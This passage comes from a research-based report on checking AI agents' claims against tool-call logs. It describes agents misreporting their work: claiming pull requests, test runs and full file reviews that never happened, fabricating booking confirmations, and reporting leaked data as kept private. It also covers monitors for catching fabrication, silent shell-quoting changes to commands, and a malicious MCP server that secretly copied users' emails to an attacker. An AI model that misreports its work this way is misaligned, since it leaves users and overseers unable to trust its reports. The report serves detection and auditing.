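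### When a missing call disproves a claim

One agent in the SWE-chat sessions reported "Created PR #117". Its log contained commands that inspected an automated test run, but none that created a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a shared codebase. Another agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged both claims unsupported.

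A missing entry disproves a claim only if the log covers every way the agent could have acted. If the shop's agent can run shell commands, it could send the email with a short script, and the gateway would record no email call. The agent could also pass the job to a second agent with its own connection to the mail company. An investigator would have to list the agent's tools, credentials and helpers, and check that any use of them leaves a record, before treating the missing call as proof.

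Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) designed OverclaimBench to test whether coding agents report their work accurately. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, they asked agents to review sets of files, then searched the tool responses for text from each file. Many agents delegated parts of the review to subagents, which are other agents they start themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs. The agents' software stores subagents' activity in different ways, so the researchers had to add those records to the main log before searching it. Otherwise, an agent whose subagents had read every file could have looked as if it were lying.

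A claimed effect can also be real even if the agent made no separate call to produce it. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent said that installing a project's software packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The agent never checked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim because the records showed that the file was absent before the installation and that the installation succeeded, and because such an installation normally creates the file. Similarly, if a payment company emails receipts itself, the customer could have a receipt that the agent never sent.

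The logic is reversed when an agent says that it did *not* do something. A single logged email to the customer refutes "I did not contact the customer", even if the log has gaps, but confirming that claim requires a complete log.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim of this type. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested agents on routine office and customer-service tasks, including a refund for a customer whose record carried internal risk flags. The agent recognised that it must not reveal the flags, revealed them in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. If an agent replies through a chat window instead of a tool, a gateway log will not contain the message that disproves such a report.

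### Omissions, counts and order

Most reports leave out most of the work. In the SWE-chat sessions, they referred to about one logged action in eleven. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence like "I updated all seven pages" would account for only one edit. But a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so a complete account was unlikely.

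An omission is therefore weak evidence that a report is misleading. It matters more if the missing action would have changed the reader's decision. The shop would hardly care if the agent left out a search for the customer's name, but it would want to know about a refund request that timed out. Someone reading a long log could start with errors, repeated requests and calls to tools that can change something.

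Counts are easy to check when the log contains the underlying list. An agent in Yang and colleagues' study added four files to a to-do list and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. Other counts can't be checked because the log has no list to compare them with. One SWE-chat report mentioned 39 modified files, and the log showed only a handful of edits, but the number might still have been right because a single command can change many files.

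An agent's report may list events in the order the agent planned them rather than the order in which they happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the steps that agents planned, carried out and reported. When agents kept to their plans, their reports tended to follow the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the reported sequence resembled the abandoned plan. The comparison is crude, because it sorts all steps into six broad types and the reports contain few claims. Even so, readers should use the log's timestamps to check whether an agent looked up an order before or after issuing the refund.

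### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues gave the five review tasks in OverclaimBench to 12 models. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, and in another 27.5% it did not mention any unread files.

Under the lenient standard used, a file counted as read if a tool response contained at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. A file name in a request did not count, so a gateway that stored only arguments could not support this check.

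The false claims would have mattered to a user, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. However, the researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates are weak evidence about a job as short as a refund.

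AI companies look for the same problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' testing and risks, score the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

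Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation of OpenAI's o3 by the AI research organisation Transluce as earlier evidence that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews they still claimed to have read everything or failed to disclose the gap.

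False claims about actions seem much rarer among the errors that users catch. Of the conceded claims that Yang and colleagues sorted by type, most overstated success, and only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or when. By that figure, the log's strongest check would apply to only a small share of the errors. But the sample depends on what users notice, and they may never find out that an agent skipped a file, while they can easily see that a bug remains after a supposed fix.

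### A reservation nobody saw and a missing attachment

In another of the two institutes' tasks, an agent had to book flights on a travel website and add them to a calendar. It clicked "Pay" using a browser tool, and the tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see any changes. The agent waited without taking one, then wrote that it could see the message "Payment has been completed". A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details.

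It then created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete.

No tool response in the log contained a confirmation, so the agent's statement that it saw one is false. The log does not show whether the website accepted the booking. It would show that the agent created the calendar events, and a traveller who opened the calendar would find them there as promised. The events could still mislead someone checking the report, because they only repeat the agent's unsupported claim and are not independent evidence of a reservation.

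Baek and colleagues also describe an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email said the handbook was attached, but the call that sent it contained no attachment. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted that it could not read the file and would be unable to attach it. The model that graded the run caught the mistake by comparing the email's text with the rest of the call. The mistake would not have been visible in a log that recorded only `send_email` and "ok".

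In both cases the tools did what the agent asked, but the agent reported it incorrectly. A tool can also alter a command and still return a confirmation, which will lead an honest agent to report something false.

### When the report agrees with a bad response

A report can match every response in the log and still be wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail on purpose and examined the agents' answers. The agents had eight tools for handling files, running shell commands, querying databases, making web requests and doing arithmetic. The tools operated on a real file system, SQLite databases and a local web server.

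The researchers wrote 30 multi-step tasks, each with a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it if a tool failed. They introduced nine types of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, denied permissions and incomplete results. Some faults could clear up if the agent tried again, and others were permanent.

Across 2,100 runs with an assigned fault, four agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs they failed honestly, for example by saying that the data was unavailable. In the remaining 17.3% they fabricated, which in this study means asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

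The type of fault affected how often agents fabricated more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data and 15.3% when the system denied permission, in which case they mostly reported the failure. Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the response caused this difference by introducing faults at the same point in the same tasks and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

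"Fabricate" is perhaps a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows and the agent added up those. The log would show a successful read and a total that matched the returned rows.

The same could happen with order 1042. If the customer paid $65 for two items and the lookup tool returned only the first, the agent might report that the customer had paid $40. The log would match the agent's report, and only the order database would show the second item.

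### What a monitor could catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second, stronger model as a monitor. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each later step and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its final answer, ordinary code checked the answer's main values against the tool outputs. For sums, averages and counts, the code recalculated the result from the retrieved rows, since a correct total may not appear in any single tool response. The monitor then checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one in the task. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

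With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version of the monitor, which only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never intervened, because it acted only after an error, and the tool had returned none. The code could not help much either, because the agent's figures matched the rows it had received. Telling agents never to invent a value did not reduce fabrication on partial data. If nothing indicates that the data is incomplete, an agent can break that rule without detecting it.

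### Outcome claims against the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims of success with the state of a database. Its main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which an automatic check had established whether the agent left the database as the task required. In one failed airline task, the agent told the customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of the refund.

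Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. Advani sorted the claims by the wording of the closing message, and human labels agreed in 91.5% of sampled cases. Some of these claims may have been true, because an agent may have completed the part it mentioned and failed at another.

In telecom tasks, the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks could also check and change the state of the system, which may have discouraged unfounded claims. But telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

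The log can show that an outcome claim is false if the outcome required a call that the agent never made. In a second set of tasks, involving shopping, payments and other personal apps, Advani found that many false claims of success followed a series of calls that only read data. If the task was to buy something and a complete log contains no purchase call, the claim can be rejected without checking the shop's records. If the log does contain a purchase call and a response that suggests it succeeded, the log still can't show whether the claim is true.

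Models can miss such evidence when they read a log. Advani asked five models to judge the customer-service conversations. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to trust confident closing messages. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar bias when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to match claims to logged actions. The model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

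Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, a checker built on the newer GPT-6 Astra. It compares individual claims in a report with the records and returns the relevant evidence. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, so much of the improvement came from the method.

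FaithDetector's task was also easier than that of Advani's judges, because it checked whether the records supported each claim rather than whether the agent had succeeded. It could flag "The customer now has the money" because the last recorded status was "pending". It would have no basis for flagging the $32,000 revenue figure, which followed correctly from the incomplete data in the log.

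## Does the tool run the call that was logged?

The tool usually runs the call that was logged, but not always. The log records the call as it passed the gateway or the tracing code. Other programs may then write the call out as text and parse it to work out which program to run and with what arguments. Each time this happens, a quotation mark can disappear or a word can change meaning.

Suppose the shop's email tool works by running this command on another machine:

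```
send_email --text 'We refunded $40'
```

A shell is a program that reads and runs commands like this one. Bash, a common shell, leaves text inside single quotes unchanged. But if the email tool puts the whole command inside double quotes to send it to the other machine, the local shell fills in any variables first. Bash treats `$4` as a variable, which is normally empty, so the customer reads "We refunded 0". The gateway log still contains `$40` and the response "queued".

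*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real commands change between the agent's call and execution. It tests for "intent-execution correspondence", meaning that the action that runs is the one the agent's call specifies. "Intent" covers only the call, so a wrong command that runs exactly as written still counts as corresponding, as does a call that arrives intact but has unexpected effects.

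### Five hops from the command to the program

The study uses "hop" for each point where one side writes the call out and another parses it. A shell command has five:

1. Tool serialization: the harness packs the arguments into a message, and the tool unpacks them.
2. Host wrapper: the harness hands the command to a shell, often with some text of its own around it.
3. Shell parse: the shell splits the command into words and fills in variables.
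4. Process interface: the operating system starts the program and passes on the arguments.
5. Target parser: the program interprets its arguments, for example as Python code.

An agent's transcript contains the command the model wrote and the response that came back. It does not contain what any hop received.

Windows and Linux differ most in how one program starts another. On Linux, the first program can pass the new one a list of separate arguments, but on Windows it has to build a single command line, as the Git developer Schindelin explains in *Merge branch 'fix-msys2-quoting-bugs'*, and the new program splits that line again. Windows programs don't all split it by the same rules. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, is built on MSYS2, which removes quotation marks differently from the rest of Windows. Git therefore needs two routines for adding them, according to Schindelin (2019)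 in *mingw*.

### One commit message, character by character

Suppose a coding agent on Windows saves its work with the version-control program Git. It uses the shell Windows PowerShell 5.1 and puts one word of its message in double quotes:

```
git commit -m 'Fix "refund" label'
```

PowerShell parses the arguments and then joins them into one string for the outside program, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* describes. Because the message contains spaces, version 5.1 puts double quotes around it, but it does not mark the double quotes already inside as part of the text:

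```
git commit -m "Fix "refund" label"
```

Git then reads the message from left to right:

| Characters | Meaning to Git |
|---|---|
| `"` | Quoted text begins |
| `Fix` and a space | Text |
| `"` | Quoted text ends |
| `refund` | More text in the same argument, since no space came before it |
| `"` | Quoted text begins again |
| A space and `label` | Text |
| `"` | Quoted text ends |

Git stores the message as `Fix refund label` and reports a successful commit. If the agent had written `Fix "refund sent" label`, the space after "refund" would have been outside the quotes, so Git would have received the message `Fix refund` and a separate argument, `sent label`. It would have treated that argument as a file name and probably rejected it.

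*Quoting issues with PowerShell*, from the documentation for Microsoft's cloud command-line tool, Azure CLI, gives an example in which PowerShell strips the quotes inside a JSON argument, so `{"key": "value"}` arrives as `{key: value}`. It recommends putting the JSON in a file instead. Since version 7.3, PowerShell normally preserves inner quotes, but on Windows it keeps the old behaviour for some kinds of program, including `.cmd` files such as Azure CLI's own.

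Yang, Li and colleagues found four mechanisms that change a call:

- Quote consumption removes quotation marks because a program parses the text a second time, as with "refund".
- Re-expansion gives a special meaning to text that should have stayed literal. The `$40` in the email is an example, and so is `%PATH%` in a Windows batch file.
- Truncation cuts the command short. The older Windows shell cmd.exe stops at the first line break, and MSYS2 cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 UTF-16 code units, or roughly that many characters. The study also puts MSYS2's habit of merging two backslashes into one under this heading.
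- An arity change alters the number of arguments, as when `sent label` split off from the commit message.

### Replaying commands without running them

To find out how often this happens, the researchers needed to see what each hop had received in real work. Rerunning the recorded commands would have been unsafe, since a repeated refund command could pay the customer twice. So they kept each harness's way of starting a command and replaced only the program that would have executed it, using a probe that reported what it received and did nothing else. For Git Bash, the probe was a file that Bash reads before it runs a command. For programs started from PowerShell, it was a stand-in program that recorded the list of arguments.

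Comparing the text sent with the text received produces false alarms, because different texts can mean the same thing. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. The researchers therefore used the receiving program's own parser to decide whether the action had changed. Their verdicts matched a reference based on two annotators' labels for all 115 pairs of texts. Comparing the texts directly wrongly classed 15 of the 35 pairs with unchanged actions as changed.

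The main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made on Windows for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. The researchers labelled calls "exposed" if they were of a type that could change. A Bash call counts if it contains a pair of backslashes, a block of multi-line text or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call counts if it passes certain kinds of fixed argument to an outside program, such as one with a double quote or a space.

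| Shell | Exposed calls | Changed in the replay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Windows PowerShell 5.1 | 4,491 | 297 | 6.6% |
| Both | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

About 2.5% of all 47,828 calls changed. Both shells matter in practice because Claude Code uses PowerShell on Windows computers without Git Bash, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). The risk depended heavily on the command's contents. Of the exposed Bash calls with a pair of backslashes, 67.0% changed, and so did every call of 8,000 characters or more.

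### Changes with and without an error

Of the 902 Bash calls, 227 were delivered intact by a repair tool that the researchers built and the developers used for the last three weeks. One more was refused approval. Among the rest, 663 had lost backslashes. In 535 of those 663 (80.7%), the wrong action ran and the response contained neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quotation marks.

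A lost backslash can cause an error much later. Suppose an agent writes a Python file containing the folder name `"C:\\shop\\new"`. If each pair becomes a single backslash, the file contains `"C:\shop\new"`, and Python reads the `\n` as a line break. The file exists and the command that wrote it succeeded, but the program will look for its data in a folder that doesn't exist. The log would still show the correct folder name.

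Truncation was easier to notice. In the replay, 11 truncated commands ran without the repair, and all of them failed with an error. But the error can suggest the wrong cause, because it normally describes a mistake in the command. The recorded sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parse errors, and in 306 of these the agent had written valid text that changed before it reached the parser.

Anyone who trusts the response will then blame the agent. The researchers gave 102 failures to an AI judge that an earlier study had designed to find the cause of failed runs. It blamed the model for 97 of them, although, according to the reference labels, the path caused 56. A log reader can do better by having the right shell parse the logged command without running it, a simple test from the researchers' study. If the command doesn't parse, the agent wrote it wrongly. If it does, something further along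 may have changed it.

These errors also suggest that the 10.0% is too low for the sessions studied. The replay used the shortest wrapper text that a harness generates, but some real sessions had longer wrapper text, which left less room for the command. In 231 of the 306 cases, the command stayed intact in the replay but not in the original session.

### Linux and the extra shell

On Linux, commands that the harness passed directly to the shell as an argument arrived unchanged. That held for 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers and 161,214 Codex calls from sessions set aside as a further check.

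Commands changed on Linux only when the harness handled them in some other way first. Terminus-2, for example, types commands into an interactive terminal as a person would. In that terminal, a tab makes the shell complete a word, and an exclamation mark can make it look up an earlier command. In public test runs, the researchers found 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a tab or a risky exclamation mark, and 186 of those batches changed.

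An extra shell can do far more harm. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight model configurations write one Bash command for each of 56 tasks. They ran every command directly, then again inside double quotes, which is the mistake in the invented email tool. The success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Correct escaping, which marks special characters so that they stay literal, eliminated the loss.

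The researchers judged success by the final state of the files and other data. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs had returned exit code zero, which normally means success. A log that kept the exit code but not the resulting files would have made those runs look successful.

Most of the tasks deliberately contain awkward text, so the losses don't predict how often ordinary commands fail. The double quotes are realistic, though. When Li and colleagues sent the same commands through ssh, a standard program for running remote commands, seven configurations lost exactly as many tasks as before and the eighth differed by one.

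They also tried telling the models about the double quotes. Six of the eight configurations adapted and recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, but their new commands did much worse than the originals when run directly. So a reader can't always tell from a logged command whether it was right, because a command may need odd-looking backslashes for the path it has to take and may fail without them.

### MCP servers behind a gateway

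When an agent reaches a tool through MCP, most of these changes happen on the far side of the gateway:

```
agent → harness → gateway (log) → MCP server → shell or operating system → program
```

Yang, Li and colleagues sent 20 test values with quotes, backslashes, line breaks and other special characters to 22 MCP servers. Ten servers changed at least one value. The test did not measure how often servers change values in normal use. On Windows, four of the six servers that passed the call to a shell as a single string changed a value. The researchers also ran four of those six servers on Linux, where none changed a value.

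Problems can also occur without a shell. On Windows, the file-system server, which reads and writes files for agents, gave an unexpected result for a file name containing a colon. Suppose the shop's agent asks it to save a note as `refund:1042`. Windows takes `refund` as the file name and writes the note to an alternate data stream named `1042`, which is extra content attached to the file that a normal folder listing doesn't show. The folder then contains a file called `refund` that looks empty, and the server reports success.

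The gateway log would contain correct copies of the name `refund:1042` and the successful response. Windows interprets the colon only after the gateway has recorded the argument and passed it on, and that interpretation is never sent back through the gateway, so storing more of each message would not help. Tracing code inside the server could record the name or command that the server passes on, but it would do so before the operating system and the program parse it.

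Two other servers altered calls in smaller ways. One that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash. The other, for SQLite databases, was asked to describe a table whose name needed quotation marks and described a nonexistent table instead. Both reported success, and neither server's tool description mentioned the change.

The shop's refund call is probably safer than its email. If the refund tool sends the order number and amount to the payment company as data, no shell is involved, and neither 1042 nor 40 contains a character that a parser could misread. An email to a customer can contain such characters, including quotation marks, dollar signs and line breaks.

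### What agents did after a changed call

In one experiment, 13 models each tried three times to make a Git commit whose message contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command. The harness added the command to the end of a PowerShell command line, which can change a call at two hops, and only 1 of the 39 runs stored the intended message. In 19 of the failed runs, the agent reported success. The log of such a run would contain a correct command and a report of success, so the error would be visible only in the repository, which would contain the wrong message or no new commit.

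A larger set of tests used tasks with text likely to trigger a change to the call. Agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as completed. This result is weaker than it looks because some of the runs failed for reasons unrelated to a changed call, and agents also falsely claim success when their calls arrive intact. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may check their work more carefully.

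Showing agents what had happened did not help much. When the response included the command as sent and as received, two of the models did not do significantly better on a set of tasks made up of several dependent calls. In the real sessions, agents recovered from 162 of the 306 misleading parse errors by retrying. They gave up on 30 after retrying and did not retry the other 114.

### One company's developers and a repair tool

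The researchers' remedy is INTACT, the tool that delivered the 227 calls intact. It passes a command in a form that the troublesome hop does not parse, for instance by saving it in a file for the shell to read. If no safe form exists, it refuses the call and reports to the agent what did not run. The researchers replayed the recorded actions from 173 test cases that had failed after a changed call, this time with INTACT in place, and 137 (79.2%) passed. None of 187 failures without a changed call did, which is good evidence that the changes caused the 137 failures.

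A company ships INTACT in a commercial product, so its creators have some interest in the problem looking large. The 10.0% depends on which calls they counted as exposed, and it comes from six people at one company who may write unusual commands. For two outside developers on Windows, 5 of 605 exposed calls were changed in one group and 2 of 52 in another, or about 1% overall, and all seven changes were silent.

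The evidence that the problem exists is much stronger than the evidence of how common it is. Microsoft and the Azure CLI developers document the loss of quotation marks. Schindelin's *mingw (t5580): document bug when cloning from backslashed UNC paths* describes a related fault in Git for Windows, involving the first of the two backslashes that begin a network address.

Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's release notes, first listed version 2.1.335 on December 3. In that version, on the Pro and Max plans, Claude Code either passes long Bash commands on Windows to the shell whole or rejects them with a message. The entry does not mention merged backslashes, which caused most of the silent changes in Git Bash. To judge whether a long command in an older log reached the shell whole, an investigator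 would need to know the developer's Claude Code version and plan at the time.

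## Why does a successful response not show what changed?

Even if a tool carries out exactly the call in the log, its response may describe the change incorrectly or incompletely, or report it before it is complete. An exact copy of that response in the log will have the same faults.

### When a response is enough

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call with four symbols, (a, r, S, S′). For the $40 refund they would stand for the following:

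| Symbol | Meaning | Refund call | In the gateway log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The action the agent requests | Refund $40 on order 1042 | Yes |
| r | The response the agent receives | Refund re_881, pending | Yes |
| S | The true state before the call | No refund on the order | No |
| S′ | The true state after the call | One $40 refund, pending | Only as far as r describes it |

They call a tool atomic if and only if:

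r ≡ (S → S′)

This means that the response fully specifies the change from the old state to the new one. When it does, a log of a and r is enough to establish the change. Otherwise, the same a and r can fit several changes. After a timeout, for example, the log entry is the same whether or not the payment company created a refund, so the entry can't show whether it did.

Mansoor and colleagues liken their definition to atomicity in databases, where a transaction either takes effect completely (it "commits") or has no effect. But database atomicity concerns only the change, while their definition also covers the message that reports it. For example, a database can commit a refund record in full and then lose its connection before it confirms. The agent then receives an error even though the transaction was atomic.

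No real tool meets the definition if it is read literally, because no response describes everything that changed. Someone checking a log needs the response to be faithful about the facts in dispute, such as whether order 1042 has exactly one $40 refund. They also have to choose a moment for S′, because a refund that is pending just after the call may fail weeks later.

### Timeouts and hidden retries

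Mansoor and colleagues list four ways a response can fail to match the system's state: timeouts after the request is sent, delayed visibility, partial success, and conflicts with other writers.

In a timeout, the payment company may create the refund but fail to answer within the time limit:

```
log:    create_refund  order 1042, $40    error: timed out
state:  refund re_880, $40, pending
```

The agent sees an error even though the refund went through, so retrying pays the customer twice. Better reasoning about the task wouldn't help, because the agent chose the right tool and arguments but doesn't have the payment company's record of the refund. Mansoor and colleagues therefore propose checking the system state before any retry.

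A retry can also happen beyond the gateway. For example, the MCP server's code may repeat its request to the payment company whenever it gets no answer. In this pattern, called at-least-once delivery, the sender keeps trying until it receives an acknowledgement, so the receiver may carry out the request more than once.

```
log:    create_refund  order 1042, $40    re_881, pending
state:  refunds re_880 and re_881, $40 each
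```

The log contains one call and one successful response, but the order has two refunds. This is a silent divergence, which means that the effect differs from the logged call or response and no error reveals the difference. Counting the refund calls in the log would undercount the refunds.

### Stale reads

Large services often keep several copies of their data, and a change takes time to reach all of them. Many guarantee only eventual consistency, which means that every copy will eventually return the latest value if nobody makes further changes. Until then, a read may come from a copy that has not received the change.

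```
log:    create_refund  order 1042, $40    re_881, pending
        get_order      order 1042         refunds: none
state:  refund re_881, $40, pending
```

Here the response to the refund call is right and the response to the later read is out of date. The agent may conclude that the refund failed and issue another, or an investigator may conclude that the refund tool gave a false response. If the two entries are less than a second apart, a stale copy is a likely explanation, and reading the order again would probably settle the question. But eventual consistency doesn't guarantee when a copy will be updated, so a second read that finds no refund doesn't prove that none exists.

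### Partial changes and other writers

Some tools do several things in one call. Suppose the shop's refund tool requests the refund from the payment company and then marks the order as refunded in the shop's own database. The database update fails, but the tool's developer wrote the response to depend only on the payment company's answer:

```
log:    refund_order   order 1042, $40    ok
state:  refund re_881, $40, pending
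        order 1042 still marked "paid"
```

A colleague who opens the order the next day may refund it again. Mansoor and colleagues note that an API may return HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, after applying only some of the intended changes.

A quick look at the system can also miss a partial change. In one test task, an agent had to record an invoice in a simulated system where the invoice's row could exist with required fields missing. A check that only looked for the row would have passed even without those fields. The task instead needs a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the system state if the call did its work. For the invoice, the row must exist, and its invoice number and amount must match the request. Nobody can derive this postcondition from the API call alone, because it depends on what the task is for.

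Conflicts arise when somebody else changes the data after the agent last read it. In the version Mansoor and colleagues describe, the agent's action then fails. The error may be accurate but misleading. If someone refunded order 1042 by hand a minute earlier, the agent's attempt may fail because nothing is left to refund, and the agent reports that it could not refund the customer, even though the customer is getting the $40.

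The conflict can also go unnoticed. Suppose the agent reads the order, adds a note and writes the whole record back. In between, the customer changes the delivery address on the shop's website:

```
log:    get_order      order 1042         address: 5 Mill Lane
        update_order   order 1042         ok
                       address: 5 Mill Lane
                       note: refunded
state:  note saved
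        customer's new address overwritten
```

The tool did what the call specified, so "ok" is a fair response. The log does not contain the new address because the customer's edit never went through the gateway. Many databases let developers prevent such overwrites by giving each record a version number and rejecting any write based on an old version. The agent would then get an error, which the log would show.

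### Work that continues after the response

HTTP has a success code, 202, for work that a server has accepted but not finished, such as the "pending" refund or the "queued" email. A developer can easily lose this distinction by having the MCP server turn every HTTP success code into "ok". The log entry for an accepted refund will then look the same as the entry for a finished one.

MCP's Tasks extension, which lets a server answer with a handle and finish the work later, makes the delay visible. A slow refund might leave these entries:

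```
log:    tools/call  create_refund, order 1042, $40    task t_19, working
        tasks/get   t_19                              working
        tasks/get   t_19                              completed: re_881, pending
state:  refund re_881 waiting for the bank
```

The last log entry marks the task "completed" because the MCP server has finished handling the call, but the refund is still "pending" with the payment company. Someone who saw only the task's status on a dashboard could mistake the completed call for a completed refund.

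The log also records a task's final status only if someone requests it. If the harness shuts down after the second entry, the server may still finish the job, but no later `tasks/get` reply will pass through the gateway, so the log will end at "working" whether or not the refund later went out.

Similarly, a cancelled task may still have taken effect. If the payment company has already accepted the refund, the MCP server can stop waiting for the answer, but that does not reverse the refund. An investigator who finds a cancelled refund task would need to ask the payment company whether the refund exists.

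### Effects that the response leaves out

A response usually covers the change that the caller asked for. Other changes may follow from it automatically. A database trigger, for example, is a rule stored in the database that runs whenever certain data changes. Suppose the shop has triggers that put an item back in stock and remove the customer's loyalty points when an order becomes "refunded":

```
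log:    update_order   order 1042, status: refunded    1 row updated
state:  order 1042 marked "refunded"
        stock of the item raised by 1
        40 loyalty points removed
```

The response is correct because the update itself affected one row, and the count excludes the rows that the triggers changed. If the customer had kept the item, the stock figure would now be wrong, and the log would contain no call to change the stock figure.

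The count can also be too high. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, counts rows that matched the request even if their values stayed the same. If order 1042 was already "refunded", the response would still be "1 row updated". To know whether the call changed anything, a reader would need S, the state before the call, which the log doesn't contain.

Some commands print only what they failed to do. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on the forum of the coding editor Cursor, describes an agent that tried to delete one folder on a user's D: drive. The user believes that a backslash before the closing quotation mark altered the argument on the way, changing the target to the root of the drive. The command included an option that makes Windows delete everything without asking and print nothing about the files it removes. It printed errors for files it could not remove, some of them far outside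 the intended folder, and ended with an error code. The agent treated these errors as a harmless failure to clean up.

The response in that case did not list the deleted files, but the paths in its error messages showed that the command had been working outside its folder. Someone reading the log could have learned that the deletions had gone much too far, but not which files were gone.

Postconditions don't rule out extra effects, because they list what should be true but not what else should have stayed the same. In Mansoor and colleagues' other task, for example, the agent must activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition they write out checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so it would hold even if the customer had received three.

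### An email server with a hidden recipient

A tool's developer can also add an effect on purpose and keep it out of the response. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' emails. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, the attacker had taken the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server, added a line and published the result under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

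The extra line put the attacker's address in each email's BCC field, where other recipients could not see it. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quotes Koi's Idan Dardikman, who said the package had been "quietly copying every email to the developer's personal server" since version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version and method.

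If the shop had used this server, a gateway in front of it would have recorded something like this:

```
log:    send_email     to: customer       sent
state:  email sent to customer
        hidden copy sent to the attacker
```

The log is accurate, since the agent asked for one recipient and the customer received the email. The server added the other recipient after the call had passed the gateway. A check that the customer had received the email would also have succeeded. Postmark's record of the message was a better place to look, because the server had to give Postmark the hidden address to send a copy there.

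Testing the server before adopting it might not have helped. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi found that the first fifteen versions did only what they claimed to do. Those versions spanned only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to September 15 and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. That version had been available for about eight days when Koi published its report on September 25.

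The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. This is a poor measure of the harm because it counts every version, and people may have downloaded the package without using it to send email. The case is better evidence of what a gateway log can miss than of how often MCP servers steal data.

### Wrong responses without an attacker

Ordinary bugs can make a tool misreport in more obvious ways. *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes a fault that appeared when the project's path contained `#`. Every command the agent issued returned exit code 0 with no output, but none had run. The same commands worked when the user typed them into the editor's own terminal.

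```
log:    run_command    delete old_receipts.csv    exit code 0, no output
state:  old_receipts.csv still there
```

Many commands give this response when they succeed. Deleting a file, for example, normally prints nothing. A log reader would have a better chance of telling whether a command worked if it should produce output, as a test run does. The duration might also help, because each command returned in about 40 milliseconds, which would be suspiciously fast for a large set of tests.

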